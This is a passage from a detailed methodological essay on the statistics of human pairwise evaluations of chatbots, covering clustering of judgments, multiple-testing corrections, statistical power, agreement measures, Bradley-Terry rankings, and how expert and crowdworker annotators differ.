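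design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Liu and colleagues have five judgments per conversation, so m is 5. Their percentages don't reveal r, because they don't show how the five judgments of each conversation were divided. A value of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. In similar single-turn comparisons with at least three crowdworkers per item, Lee and colleagues found agreement between 0.1 and 0.5 on Fleiss' kappa, which is closely related to r. The design effect is then:

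1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The 75 judgments provide about as much information as 34 independent ones (75 / 2.2). Some of those 34 would be ties, and fewer than 20 would have a winner.

Agreement among annotators suggests that they understand the question in the same way, but it also means that each further judgment of the same conversation adds less information. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case in medical surveys: if everyone in a cluster is identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage. If r were 1, the 75 judgments would give only as much evidence as 15 independent ones.

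Clustering can have an even larger effect in automatic tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average score. The questions therefore gave only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones.

To apply the correction to the sign test, count each win as 1, each loss as −1 and each tie as 0, so that all five judgments of a conversation stay in the calculation. The design effect then increases the standard error of the lead by the square root of 2.2, or 1.48. Only four of the six significant results remain below 0.05:

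| Result for the main system | p, assuming independence | p, with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FoCus, personality, against soft prompt-tuning | 0.000003 | 0.002 |
| FoCus, consistency, against the shallow version | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| FoCus, consistency, against soft prompt-tuning | 0.0006 | 0.018 |
| DailyDialog, dialogue act, against the shallow version | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| FoCus, consistency, against prefix-tuning | 0.006 | 0.052 |
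| DailyDialog, consistency, against prefix-tuning | 0.017 | 0.088 |

The combined DailyDialog results also weaken, with p-values of about 0.02 for dialogue acts and 0.04 for consistency. These p-values are probably still too low, because some conversations appear in more than one comparison group.

Researchers who have the individual judgments don't need to assume a value for r. They can draw whole conversations at random, with replacement, recalculate the lead each time, and see how much it varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for questions that appear in several paraphrases. With only 15 conversations, the method tends to underestimate the uncertainty. A more cautious option is to count each conversation once, as a win for the system that won more of its five judgments. One system would then have to win at least 12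 of the 15 for a significant result.

Judgments by the same person are also correlated. Lee and colleagues found one comparison in which a weaker chatbot had narrowly beaten a stronger one, Blender. They checked the replies themselves and found 54 cases where annotators had chosen the clearly worse reply. All 54 came from seven annotators, who may have been guessing. If only five people judged everything for Liu and colleagues, each person's tastes influenced a fifth of every result.

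### Twelve tests at once

A single test at the 5 percent level has at most a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which is a significant result when there is no real difference. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive can be much higher:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value must then be below 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. If all the judgments were independent, four of the 12 results would pass.

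Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 12, the next smallest below 0.05 / 11, and so on until one fails. Under this method a fifth result also passes, the lead over prefix-tuning on FoCus consistency. Both methods remain valid when the tests are related, as they are here.

How many results survive depends on how alike the judgments of one conversation are:

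| Assumed r | Design effect | Independent judgments that 75 are worth | Results below 0.05 | Results that pass Holm's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 75 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 54 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

With r at 0.3, only the lead over soft prompt-tuning on FoCus personality passes. The other differences may still be real, since the main system was ahead in 11 of the 12 results, which would be surprising if it were no better than its rivals. But the study can't show with much confidence which individual leads are real.

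Correcting for all 12 tests may seem harsh if only one of them matters. Researchers can avoid this by naming their main comparison before they collect judgments and testing it at the usual threshold. They can't choose it afterwards, because they would be tempted to pick the result that looks best. For Liu and colleagues, the natural choice would have been prefix-tuning on the questions about following instructions, where neither result was significant even before correction.

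### How many judgments are enough?

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. Lee gives a formula for the number of untied judgments, n, that a comparison needs. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 1.96 / margin²

The margin is how far the true preference is from an even split, so it is 0.10 if people prefer one system 60 percent of the time. The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 90 percent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

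The last two columns of this table show what the answer would mean for a study like that of Liu and colleagues, with half of the judgments tied, five judgments per conversation and r at 0.3:

| True preference, without ties | Untied judgments for 80% power | Untied judgments for 90% power | All judgments in such a study, for 80% power | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 | about 3,450 | about 690 |
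| 60% | 196 | 263 | about 860 | about 170 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 | about 220 | about 43 |

Detecting a margin half as large requires four times as many judgments, so a small study can be enough to show that a good chatbot is better than a terrible one, but not to compare two good ones. In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, the median pair of chatbots needed 26 untied votes for 90 percent power. Among the most evenly matched pairs, about a sixth of the total, the median was 506.

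Liu and colleagues have an average of 37 untied judgments per result. With 38 such judgments, a system needs at least 26 wins, or 68 percent, for a significant result. Even if all judgments were independent, the study would detect a true preference of 70 percent only about two-thirds of the time, a preference of 60 percent about 19 percent of the time, and a preference of 55 percent about 7 percent of the time.

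A low-powered study also exaggerates the differences it finds. If the true preference is 60 percent and only results of 68 percent or more are significant, every significant result in the right direction is at least 8 points too high. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives an example with two dialogue systems, one of which 65 percent of people prefer. A study with 100 people has more than 80 percent power and overestimates the preference only slightly when it finds a significant difference. With 25 people, power falls to about 30 percent and the overestimate is much larger.

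Card and colleagues found that small samples were common in human evaluations from a major 2019 conference on language technology. Of 117 comparisons based on Likert ratings, drawn from 41 papers, 69 percent tested 100 items or fewer. Reporting still seems to be a problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, describes the field as having largely reported results without error bars.

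Researchers have to assume a true preference when planning a study, because they can't know it in advance. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot study with 30 to 100 untied judgments. In one example, a system wins 56 percent of 50 judgments, which implies that the full study needs about 731. But with a pilot of that size, the true preference could be anywhere from about 42 to 69 percent, so the full study might need fewer than 100 judgments, or there might be no difference to find. Planning for the smallest difference worth knowing about is safer.

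Card and colleagues also warn against calculating a study's power afterwards from the observed difference, because the result only restates the p-value.

How researchers distribute their judgments matters as much as how many they collect. The standard DailyDialog test set contains 1,000 conversations, so Liu and colleagues could have asked one question about one rival and used a different conversation for each of their 900 judgments. If half had been ties and many annotators had shared the work, that study would have had 80 percent power to detect a true preference of about 57 percent. Instead, they divided the 900 judgments among 12 results and collected five for each conversation. Assuming again that r is 0.3, the true preference has to be above 80 percent for a result to have the same power.

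## What do overlapping comparison groups and repeated judgments add?

Liu and colleagues used 15 conversations in each comparison group, and five of these overlapped across groups. They also seem to have collected five judgments of every pair of replies. Both are forms of overlap, and it is also overlap when the same annotators work on several groups. Each form lets researchers estimate something different:

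| What repeats | What researchers can estimate | In the study by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversations in several comparison groups | Whether a rival did badly only because its conversations were harder | Five of 15 conversations |
| Several annotators judging the same pair of replies | How often annotators agree, and which conversations separate the systems | Probably five judgments per pair |
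| The same annotators in several groups | Whether results differ because different people judged them | Not reported |

### The same conversations for every rival

If Liu and colleagues used the same five conversations in all three groups on a dataset, that dataset contributes 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 different conversations. Without overlap, there would be 45.

Rivals are easier to compare with each other when they share conversations. Suppose rivals X and Y are equally good, and the main system leads both by 40 percentage points on hard conversations and by 10 on easy ones. If 10 of X's 15 conversations are hard but only 5 of Y's 15 are, the main system leads X by 30 points and Y by 20. X then looks worse than Y, but this difference would disappear if they were compared on the conversations they share.

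The main system led soft prompt-tuning by 31 to 4 on the personality question, but trailed prefix-tuning by 17 to 20. The five shared conversations could help show whether soft prompt-tuning did worse because its conversations were harder. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for them, and five conversations could reveal only a large difference. Prefix-tuning also scores higher on their automatic measure across the whole test set, with 66.9 percent similarity to the persona compared with 62.7 percent, so the gap is probably real.

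*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) simulated translation studies with a budget of 900 ratings and found that comparisons between two systems were more accurate when both had translated the same sentences. Sharing conversations across groups doesn't weaken any single comparison, since each rival is still compared against 15 conversations. But it makes the main system's average lead over all three rivals less reliable, because one unusual conversation can affect every group.

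### More judgments or more conversations?

Li and colleagues give the opposite advice for ACUTE-Eval, where no pair of conversations appears twice. If they have enough conversations, they also use each one only once. They found that more varied pairs made their results more robust across repeated experiments. But because no two annotators see the same pair, researchers can't measure agreement.

Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. A second judgment of the same item averages out only differences between annotators, while a judgment of a new item also averages out differences between items.

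However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 responses per item can be better than fewer. That finding concerns a different task, in which researchers use people's responses as the standard and test which of two models reproduces them more closely. Measuring how people's opinions about an item vary takes many responses to that item. In a pairwise evaluation, people's choices are the result, so the advice to spread them over many conversations fits better.

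Researchers can also combine the two approaches. With 900 judgments, they could have three annotators judge each of 100 conversations and one annotator judge each of another 600. This would cover 700 conversations and still allow an estimate of agreement.

Researchers also need to record who gave each judgment. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all labelled for safety. In one simulated comparison of two models, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each label and 0.045 when they accounted for it. In a dataset of social media comments, each group of people had labelled a batch of 20. Accounting for these groups raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

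These were labels rather than choices, but annotators also have habits when they choose. If someone who often answers "neutral" judges only one rival, that rival's share of ties will be too high compared with the others. Having the same people judge every rival prevents this.

### How to calculate agreement

Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it works for any number of annotators:

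kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, give seven example prompts, each with three judgments of the same two chatbots. Three annotators form three pairs, so each prompt has three chances for two people to agree:

| Prompt | Chose A | Chose B | Tie | Agreeing pairs of annotators |
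|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a leader or a follower? | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Do you run faster if someone chases you? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| What do you think about creativity? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Tell me something about your house? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| What is immoral? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Are you a robot? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Spiderman | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 6 | 14 of 21 |

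Observed agreement is 14/21, or 0.667. Chance agreement is the probability that two random answers match, given how common each answer is:

(5/21)² + (10/21)² + (6/21)² = 0.365

kappa = (0.667 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.475

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is 0.333. Expected disagreement is the probability that two different judgments, drawn at random from all 21, don't match. Here it is 0.667, so alpha is 0.50. With many judgments, the two coefficients are almost identical. Alpha is more flexible because it still works when some judgments are missing and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, researchers can place a tie halfway between A and B and square the distances, so that a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between either reply and a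 tie. Alpha is then 0.45.

Leaving out the ties lowers alpha to 0.42 because it removes the first prompt, where everyone agreed on a tie, but keeps the direct conflict between A and B on the second.

Frequent ties can also make kappa very low even when annotators usually agree. If A, B and ties are equally common, an observed agreement of 0.667 gives a kappa of 0.50. If 80 percent of answers are ties and the rest divide equally between A and B, chance agreement rises to 0.66, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.02. In one result from Liu and colleagues, 64 percent of judgments were ties, so two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree 49 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues report no agreement figure, so it is hard to tell whether their annotators recognised the same ties or just chose "neutral" often.

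A kappa based on a few prompts is also very uncertain. Dropping the question about running faster would raise the example's kappa from 0.475 to 0.64.

Researchers disagree about how high agreement should be. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, examined 135 papers with human evaluations of computer-generated text and found that only 24 reported agreement. Among the papers that used Fleiss' kappa, the average was 0.53. One common scale sets 0.67 as the minimum for keeping data, which would rule out most of these evaluations. Amidei and colleagues argue that this minimum is too strict, because people can reasonably differ about the quality of a text. They recommend also reporting correlation, which shows whether annotators' judgments rise and fall together even if one annotator is harsher.

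### Low agreement with a clear ranking

Lee and colleagues found clear differences between chatbots despite low agreement among judges. They evaluated ten chatbots on five sets of prompts, though no set was used to test all ten. Four sets had single-message prompts, and the fifth had three-turn excerpts from conversations written for people learning English. At least three crowdworkers, usually exactly three, judged each pair of replies and could choose a tie. About 1,000 people took part, and the project cost about $1,300.

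Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Yet on the 200 questions from Vinyals and Le, 28 of 44 comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level, when about two would be expected by chance. These comparisons covered eight chatbots and two sets of answers written by people.

This is possible because kappa and a win rate measure different things. Suppose that for every prompt, 60 percent of people prefer chatbot A's reply and 40 percent prefer B's. Two annotators will agree 52 percent of the time:

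0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

Observed and chance agreement are both 0.52, so kappa is 0. But 600 judgments would split about 360 to 240, and two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in a million studies. Kappa can also be 1 when neither chatbot wins overall, if everyone agrees that A has the better reply to half the prompts and B to the other half.

Riley and colleagues saw a similar pattern among professional translators. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly two translators ranked the systems. On single documents, the average was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both translators had rated, it rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese.

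Averaging over more prompts doesn't help when people disagree because of lasting differences in taste. Suppose 60 percent of people always choose A because they like short replies, and the rest always choose B. Kappa is again 0. If only five people judge everything, there is a 32 percent chance that B wins because at least three of them prefer long replies. Adding more people lowers that chance, but having the same five judge more prompts doesn't. Researchers can recognise the problem by looking at each annotator's choices separately.

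Rankings are also unstable when two systems are nearly equal. In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers read conversations between chatbots and label each speaker as a human or a bot. They drew smaller samples from their data to see how often the ranking changed. In one domain, 33 conversations per pair of chatbots gave the same ranking 95 percent of the time, while two other domains needed more than 40. In one of those two, most of the instability came from two chatbots of similar quality. Leaving out either one lowered the requirement to 25 conversations per pair.

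### Finding careless annotators

Repeated judgments can also reveal annotators who rarely agree with anyone else. Lee and colleagues found 54 clearly wrong choices, made by seven people. Those seven had a negative average kappa with other annotators, which supports the suspicion that they were guessing, although a few of the 1,000 people could have had such low agreement by chance.

These choices could easily have changed the result. ConvAI2, a simple baseline chatbot, beat Blender by 37 to 35 percent, or about 222 judgments to 210. If all 54 wrong choices favoured ConvAI2, removing them would put Blender ahead by 210 to 168. But removing only the choices that look wrong would unfairly favour Blender, so a fairer check would remove all of those seven people's judgments, including their choices for Blender.

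Sedoc and Ungar compared each worker's choices with those of the other annotators and removed anyone whose correlation with the others was not significantly above zero. These workers had given about 7 percent of the judgments. According to *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* (2020), keeping them would have raised the standard error by only 10 percent. This method can remove careful people with unusual tastes, which makes agreement look better than it is.

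### Prompts that can't separate chatbots

Some prompts are much better than others at distinguishing chatbots. Lee and colleagues found only 4 significant differences in 15 comparisons on 200 prompts from Twitter, but 21 in 22 on the 200 excerpts for English learners. The two sets of comparisons didn't include all the same chatbots, but the prompts were probably part of the reason for the gap. For many of the Twitter prompts, which chatbot won had little connection with which won overall. More prompts of this kind don't necessarily help. With 1,000 prompts from films, there were 4 significant differences in 10 comparisons.

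Sedoc and Ungar give "Not really" as an example of a Twitter prompt that is hard to answer without more context. They also describe an exchange that ends with "Ok", after which almost any reply would do. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) makes the related point that a prompt is of little use for comparing two models when both give equally good responses.

To find the useful prompts, Sedoc and Ungar used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the quality of the questions at the same time. Each prompt gets a score from −3 to 3, which is the number of annotators who chose B minus the number who chose A. The probability of a score of at least c is:

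P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − b)))

Here, θ is B's advantage over A, and b is the advantage above which a score of c or more is more likely than not. The value of α measures how well the prompt separates the systems. If α is close to 0, the probability hardly depends on which chatbot is better.

Sedoc and Ungar used 19 comparisons to choose prompts and a twentieth to test the choice, and repeated this for different comparisons. The best 100 of the 200 questions from Vinyals and Le gave estimates as precise as those from the full set, while a random 100 gave less precise ones. For the set of 1,000 film prompts, 150 were enough. Comparing strong chatbots also required different prompts from comparing weak ones, since a question that both chatbots in a comparison can answer easily won't show which is better.

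Selecting prompts this way reduces the work needed to find out which chatbot is better, but it can exaggerate the difference. If two chatbots reply equally well to most messages, leaving those messages out of the test will make the difference in quality look larger than it would to users.

The choice of prompts can also change the result. On the questions from Vinyals and Le, Blender beat the chatbot DialoGPT only 40 to 36 percent. On the excerpts for English learners, it won 79 to 10 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that Blender made better use of the conversation history, which single questions don't provide.

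### Ranking more than two chatbots

Win rates against different opponents are hard to combine into one ranking. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength, s, and predicts how often one beats another:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B, and B wins two-thirds of its comparisons with C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly:

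| Comparison | Calculation | Predicted share for the stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 / (4 + 2) | 67% |
| B against C | 2 / (2 + 1) | 67% |
| A against C | 4 / (4 + 1) | 80% |

The model can predict the result for A and C even if nobody has compared them, because both have faced B. If researchers instead compare A only with B, and C only with D, they can double the strengths of both C and D without changing any prediction about the comparisons they made, so they can't tell from the data whether A is better than C. When comparisons do link two groups, each group must also win at least one comparison against the other. If A and B win every comparison against C and D, their strengths have no upper limit.

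In the study by Liu and colleagues, each rival was compared only with the main system. Leaving out ties and setting the main system's strength to 1, prefix-tuning has a strength of 20/17 = 1.18 on the personality question, and soft prompt-tuning has 4/31 = 0.13. The model therefore predicts that prefix-tuning would win 90 percent of direct comparisons with soft prompt-tuning. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 73 to 97 percent. The prediction also assumes that the model is right, which can't be tested with these data because some set of strengths always fits perfectly when there is only one comparison per rival.

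Different methods can produce different rankings from the same judgments. On the questions from Vinyals and Le, Lee and colleagues ranked Blender first by the number of opponents it beat, but it came fifth in the Bradley-Terry ranking. Most of Blender's wins were narrow, and only one of its seven results against other chatbots was significant. Counting opponents treats a win by 1 point like a win by 50, while the Bradley-Terry model takes the size of the win into account.

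### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a loop like this one, because strengths always put systems in a single order. If each system wins one comparison 60 to 40 and loses the other by the same margin, all three get the same strength, and the model predicts 50 to 50 for every pair. A reader who sees only the ranking would think the systems were equal. Comparing the predictions with the actual results shows that the model doesn't fit them.

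Loops often arise by chance. If three systems are equally good, each comparison is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible sets of results form a loop. Lee and colleagues' data contain a loop in which Blender beat DialoGPT by 40 to 36 percent, DialoGPT beat ConvAI2 by 72 to 19, and ConvAI2 beat Blender by 37 to 35. Only DialoGPT's win was significant, and ConvAI2's win may have depended on seven careless annotators.

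Li and colleagues report no such loops on PersonaChat, but their engagingness results for Wizard of Wikipedia include one. A chatbot that used Wikipedia to help pick ready-made replies lost to people 38 to 62 but beat a version without Wikipedia 52 to 48. The version without Wikipedia beat people 52 to 48. The two 52 to 48 results are too close to show that the loop is real.

Loops can also be real, even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the systems like this:

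| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each comparison has a majority of two to one, but no system beats both of the others. This could happen if Ana cares most about accuracy, Ben about warmth and Chloe about brevity. A narrower question might remove the loop by getting all three to judge the same quality.

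Researchers can recognise this kind of loop only if the same people judge all three pairs on the same conversations. If the conversations differ, A might beat B on questions about facts while C beats A on small talk. Liu and colleagues can't test for loops on their five shared conversations, because annotators never compared the three rivals with each other. Collecting five judgments per question for each pair of rivals on each conversation would have added 150 judgments per dataset.

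## Does it matter whether the annotators are experts?

Liu and colleagues recruited industry researchers and graduate students in language technology. Such people know the terms in the questions and are used to reading closely. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) states that trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowdworkers do and detect differences between systems more readily, but are harder to recruit. Smith and colleagues make the same points and add that neither experts nor crowdworkers are necessarily the audience a chatbot is meant for.

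Expertise helps most with the question about dialogue acts. "Commissive" isn't an everyday word, so a crowdworker who sees only that label may not know that it includes promises, while a researcher probably does.

Researchers may know things that bias their judgements. Someone who builds chatbots may recognise a particular system's habits. An annotator who knows that a paper proposes a better way to follow instructions can guess that the reply that follows the instruction came from the new system, then favour it on consistency too. Liu and colleagues don't say whether their annotators knew the hypothesis or worked with them.

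When ties are frequent, this kind of bias can change many judgments. Suppose two equally good systems would each win 25 of 100 judgments, with 50 ties. If annotators recognise the new system and favour it in a fifth of those ties, it wins 35 to 25, or 58 percent excluding ties.

### The same test with experts and crowdworkers

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) proposes a way to train language models to repeat themselves less. It gave experts and crowdworkers the same pairwise test. Annotators read the beginning of a Wikipedia passage and two continuations, then chose the more natural one. The experts were other language-technology researchers, who used the same screen as the crowdworkers and didn't know which models they were judging.

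| Rival method | Crowdworkers: wins and losses for the new method | p | Experts: wins and losses for the new method | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling (picks each word at random from the likeliest ones) | 47–33 (59%) | 0.15 | 30–6 (83%) | 0.00007 |
| Beam blocking (prevents repeated four-word sequences) | 50–34 (60%) | 0.10 | 25–9 (74%) | 0.009 |

Experts and non-experts both preferred the new method, but only the experts' results were significant, even though the experts gave fewer than half as many judgments. By Lee's formula, it takes about 18 untied judgments to detect an 83 percent preference and about 240 to detect a 59 percent preference.

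Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups for nucleus sampling (p is about 0.01), but it could explain the gap for beam blocking. Careless clicking may also have contributed. The researchers excluded the 63 percent of workers who failed a quality check, but someone who guesses has a one in four chance of answering both control questions correctly. If guessing were the only difference between the groups, nearly three-quarters of the remaining workers' judgments would have to be guesses to lower the experts' 83 percent to 59. It is more likely that the two groups also noticed or valued different things.

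Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, found much closer agreement in a single-turn pairwise evaluation of chatbot replies. The experts, who were the paper's authors, judged 200 pairs in random order. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

| Verdict | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| New system better | 39% | 38.5% |
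| Original system better | 30% | 30% |
| Tie | 31% | 31.5% |

The authors and the crowdworkers gave the same verdict on 86 percent of pairs and opposite verdicts on 6.5 percent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. The authors presumably hoped that the new system would win, but they gave it a slightly smaller lead than the crowdworkers did.

The design helped make the crowdworkers' judgments reliable. Taking the majority vote of five workers removes many individual mistakes, and one item in ten had a known answer, which let the researchers exclude careless workers. The instructions also defined a good reply in everyday terms, as sensible, engaging and friendly.

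*Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (Pu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a study of persona dialogue, found little or no correlation between crowdworkers' scores and those of three co-authors. The co-authors scored about 450 chatbot replies from 0 to 2, and the rank correlation between pairs of co-authors averaged 0.578. Ten crowdworkers also scored each reply after brief training, but their average had a correlation of only 0.072 with the co-authors' average, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

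Pu and colleagues give two reasons. The co-authors had met several times to align their standards, and the task required rereading the persona and the conversation, which most crowdworkers don't do. The criteria were also demanding. A reply lost points for conflicting with the persona or sounding too formal, and could gain them for being surprising or seeming to come from a real person. The meetings make the co-authors' agreement hard to interpret, because people can agree on a standard that nobody else shares. Pu and colleagues don't report how well the crowdworkers agreed with one another, so the crowdworkers may have been careless or had a different idea of a good reply.

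### Four groups judge the same chatbots

In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) compared four groups of annotators, using the 400 conversations with four chatbots that they had collected for ABC-Eval. Every group rated conversations from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, on eight qualities: consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammar, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality.

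| Group | People | Conversations rated | Pairs compared | Pairs judged twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had held the conversations | 46 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Outside students | 8 | 228 | 193 | 19 |
| Professional crowdworkers | 32 | 400 | 192 | 54 |
| Chatbot developers | 3 | 177 | 72 | 11 |

The developers worked on a university chatbot but hadn't helped build any of the four chatbots in the study. Recruiting them was difficult, and after several months they had judged fewer than half of the conversations. Few outside students volunteered either, perhaps because people enjoy reading conversations less than taking part in them.

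Finch and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, except for the students who had held the conversations, since nobody else in that group judged the same ones. The results for consistency and overall quality were:

| Group | Consistency, ratings | Consistency, choices | Quality, ratings | Quality, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot developers | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
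| Professional crowdworkers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Outside students | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.15 |

The developers' perfect agreement on quality is limited evidence of reliability because it rests on only 11 pairs. If the two answers are about equally common, one disagreement would lower alpha to about 0.83, and two would lower it to about 0.65. Two people who agree 80 percent of the time would still agree on all 11 pairs about 9 percent of the time. The developers also worked on the same project, so they may already have shared ideas about what makes a good chatbot.

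To find out whether the groups would reach the same conclusions about the chatbots, Finch and colleagues compared the groups' effect sizes for each pair of chatbots. An effect size measures how far apart a group places the two chatbots. Among the groups other than the developers, effect sizes from ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2. Effect sizes from choices differed more, so Finch and colleagues recommend ratings as the more stable method when the group of annotators changes.

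The developers differed most from the other groups, often by an effect size of more than 0.4, especially when choosing. For choices, 0.4 is the gap between win rates of 50 and 69 percent. Chance can't easily explain differences this large, because at these sample sizes two groups with identical views would differ by about 0.2 on average if all judgments were independent. The same calculation suggests that the small differences in ratings between the other groups may be due to chance.

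The developers consistently saw larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did. They may have had the same tastes but made fewer random errors, which would lead them both to find larger differences and to agree more with everyone else. In 15 of the 16 combinations of quality and method, the two groups that agreed most about individual conversations included the developers. Finch and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers gave more extreme judgments when they disagreed with others, and they advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think of a chatbot.

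On consistency, the outside students and professional crowdworkers had the most similar results, both when rating and when choosing. Finch and colleagues think that people who didn't take part in a conversation judge factual qualities like this less emotionally. Annotators in a single-turn pairwise evaluation are always outsiders in this sense. But Finch and colleagues' annotators compared whole 30-turn conversations, and developers may have less of an advantage when judging single replies.

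### When experts and other readers want different things

Experts can also prefer a different system from the one non-experts prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with literary excerpts. Writers who had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing imitated the styles of 50 well-known authors, and so did several language models. Then 28 trained writers and 516 general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. Some of the AI excerpts came from ordinary models given detailed prompts, and others from models further trained on the imitated author's complete works.

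| AI excerpts from | Question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Models with extra training | Writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Models with extra training | Closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios. When asked about quality, the writers favored human writing over these models' writing and the general readers favored the models', so a study's conclusion would depend on which group it asked. Kappa for quality was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The writers' higher agreement shows that they shared a standard, but not that this standard predicts what most readers will enjoy.

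Experts and lay people sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated language models' answers above those of licensed therapists.

The people who receive a reply may sometimes disagree with experts about how well it works. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts and crowdworkers rate conversations in which one person supports another. For one set of nine questions, they also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowdworkers agreed with those people more than experts did on six of the nine, with median kappas of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

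Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support seekers may both just be generous raters. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the study's 21 questions, and the study's version of kappa falls when one group gives lower scores overall. Asking people to choose between two replies would remove that difference in generosity and show whether the experts preferred different replies.

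Lay people may also fail to notice what makes an answer correct. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts rated 22 replies as perfect, but other participants didn't find these significantly easier to act on than imperfect ones. The sample is too small to rule out a difference, but the study found no sign that users could pick out the best advice by themselves.

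### Hiding the systems and the hypothesis

Blinding means withholding information that could influence annotators' judgments. *EmoStance* (2026) describes a single-turn example in which 20 annotators gave 40 judgments each. Every item contained a conversation, one question and two replies. Annotators didn't see system names or the emotional labels that the new system used to write its replies.

Liu and colleagues had to show annotators the requested dialogue act because the question was about that act. But they could have recruited people from outside the project and told them only that the study compared chatbots.

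Annotators can still recognise a system by its style when its name is hidden. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a detection program identified 97 percent of the excerpts from prompted models as AI-generated, but only 3 percent of those from models with extra training. Among the prompted models' excerpts, the more strongly the program classified a text as AI-generated, the less often the trained writers chose it. This pattern was much weaker among general readers.

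The writers may have marked AI text down because they recognised it or simply because they disliked its style. Features such as the number of clichés explained only about 16 percent of the link between detectability and the writers' preferences. The writers may also have had a conflict of interest, because they had written the human excerpts, although none of them judged their own.

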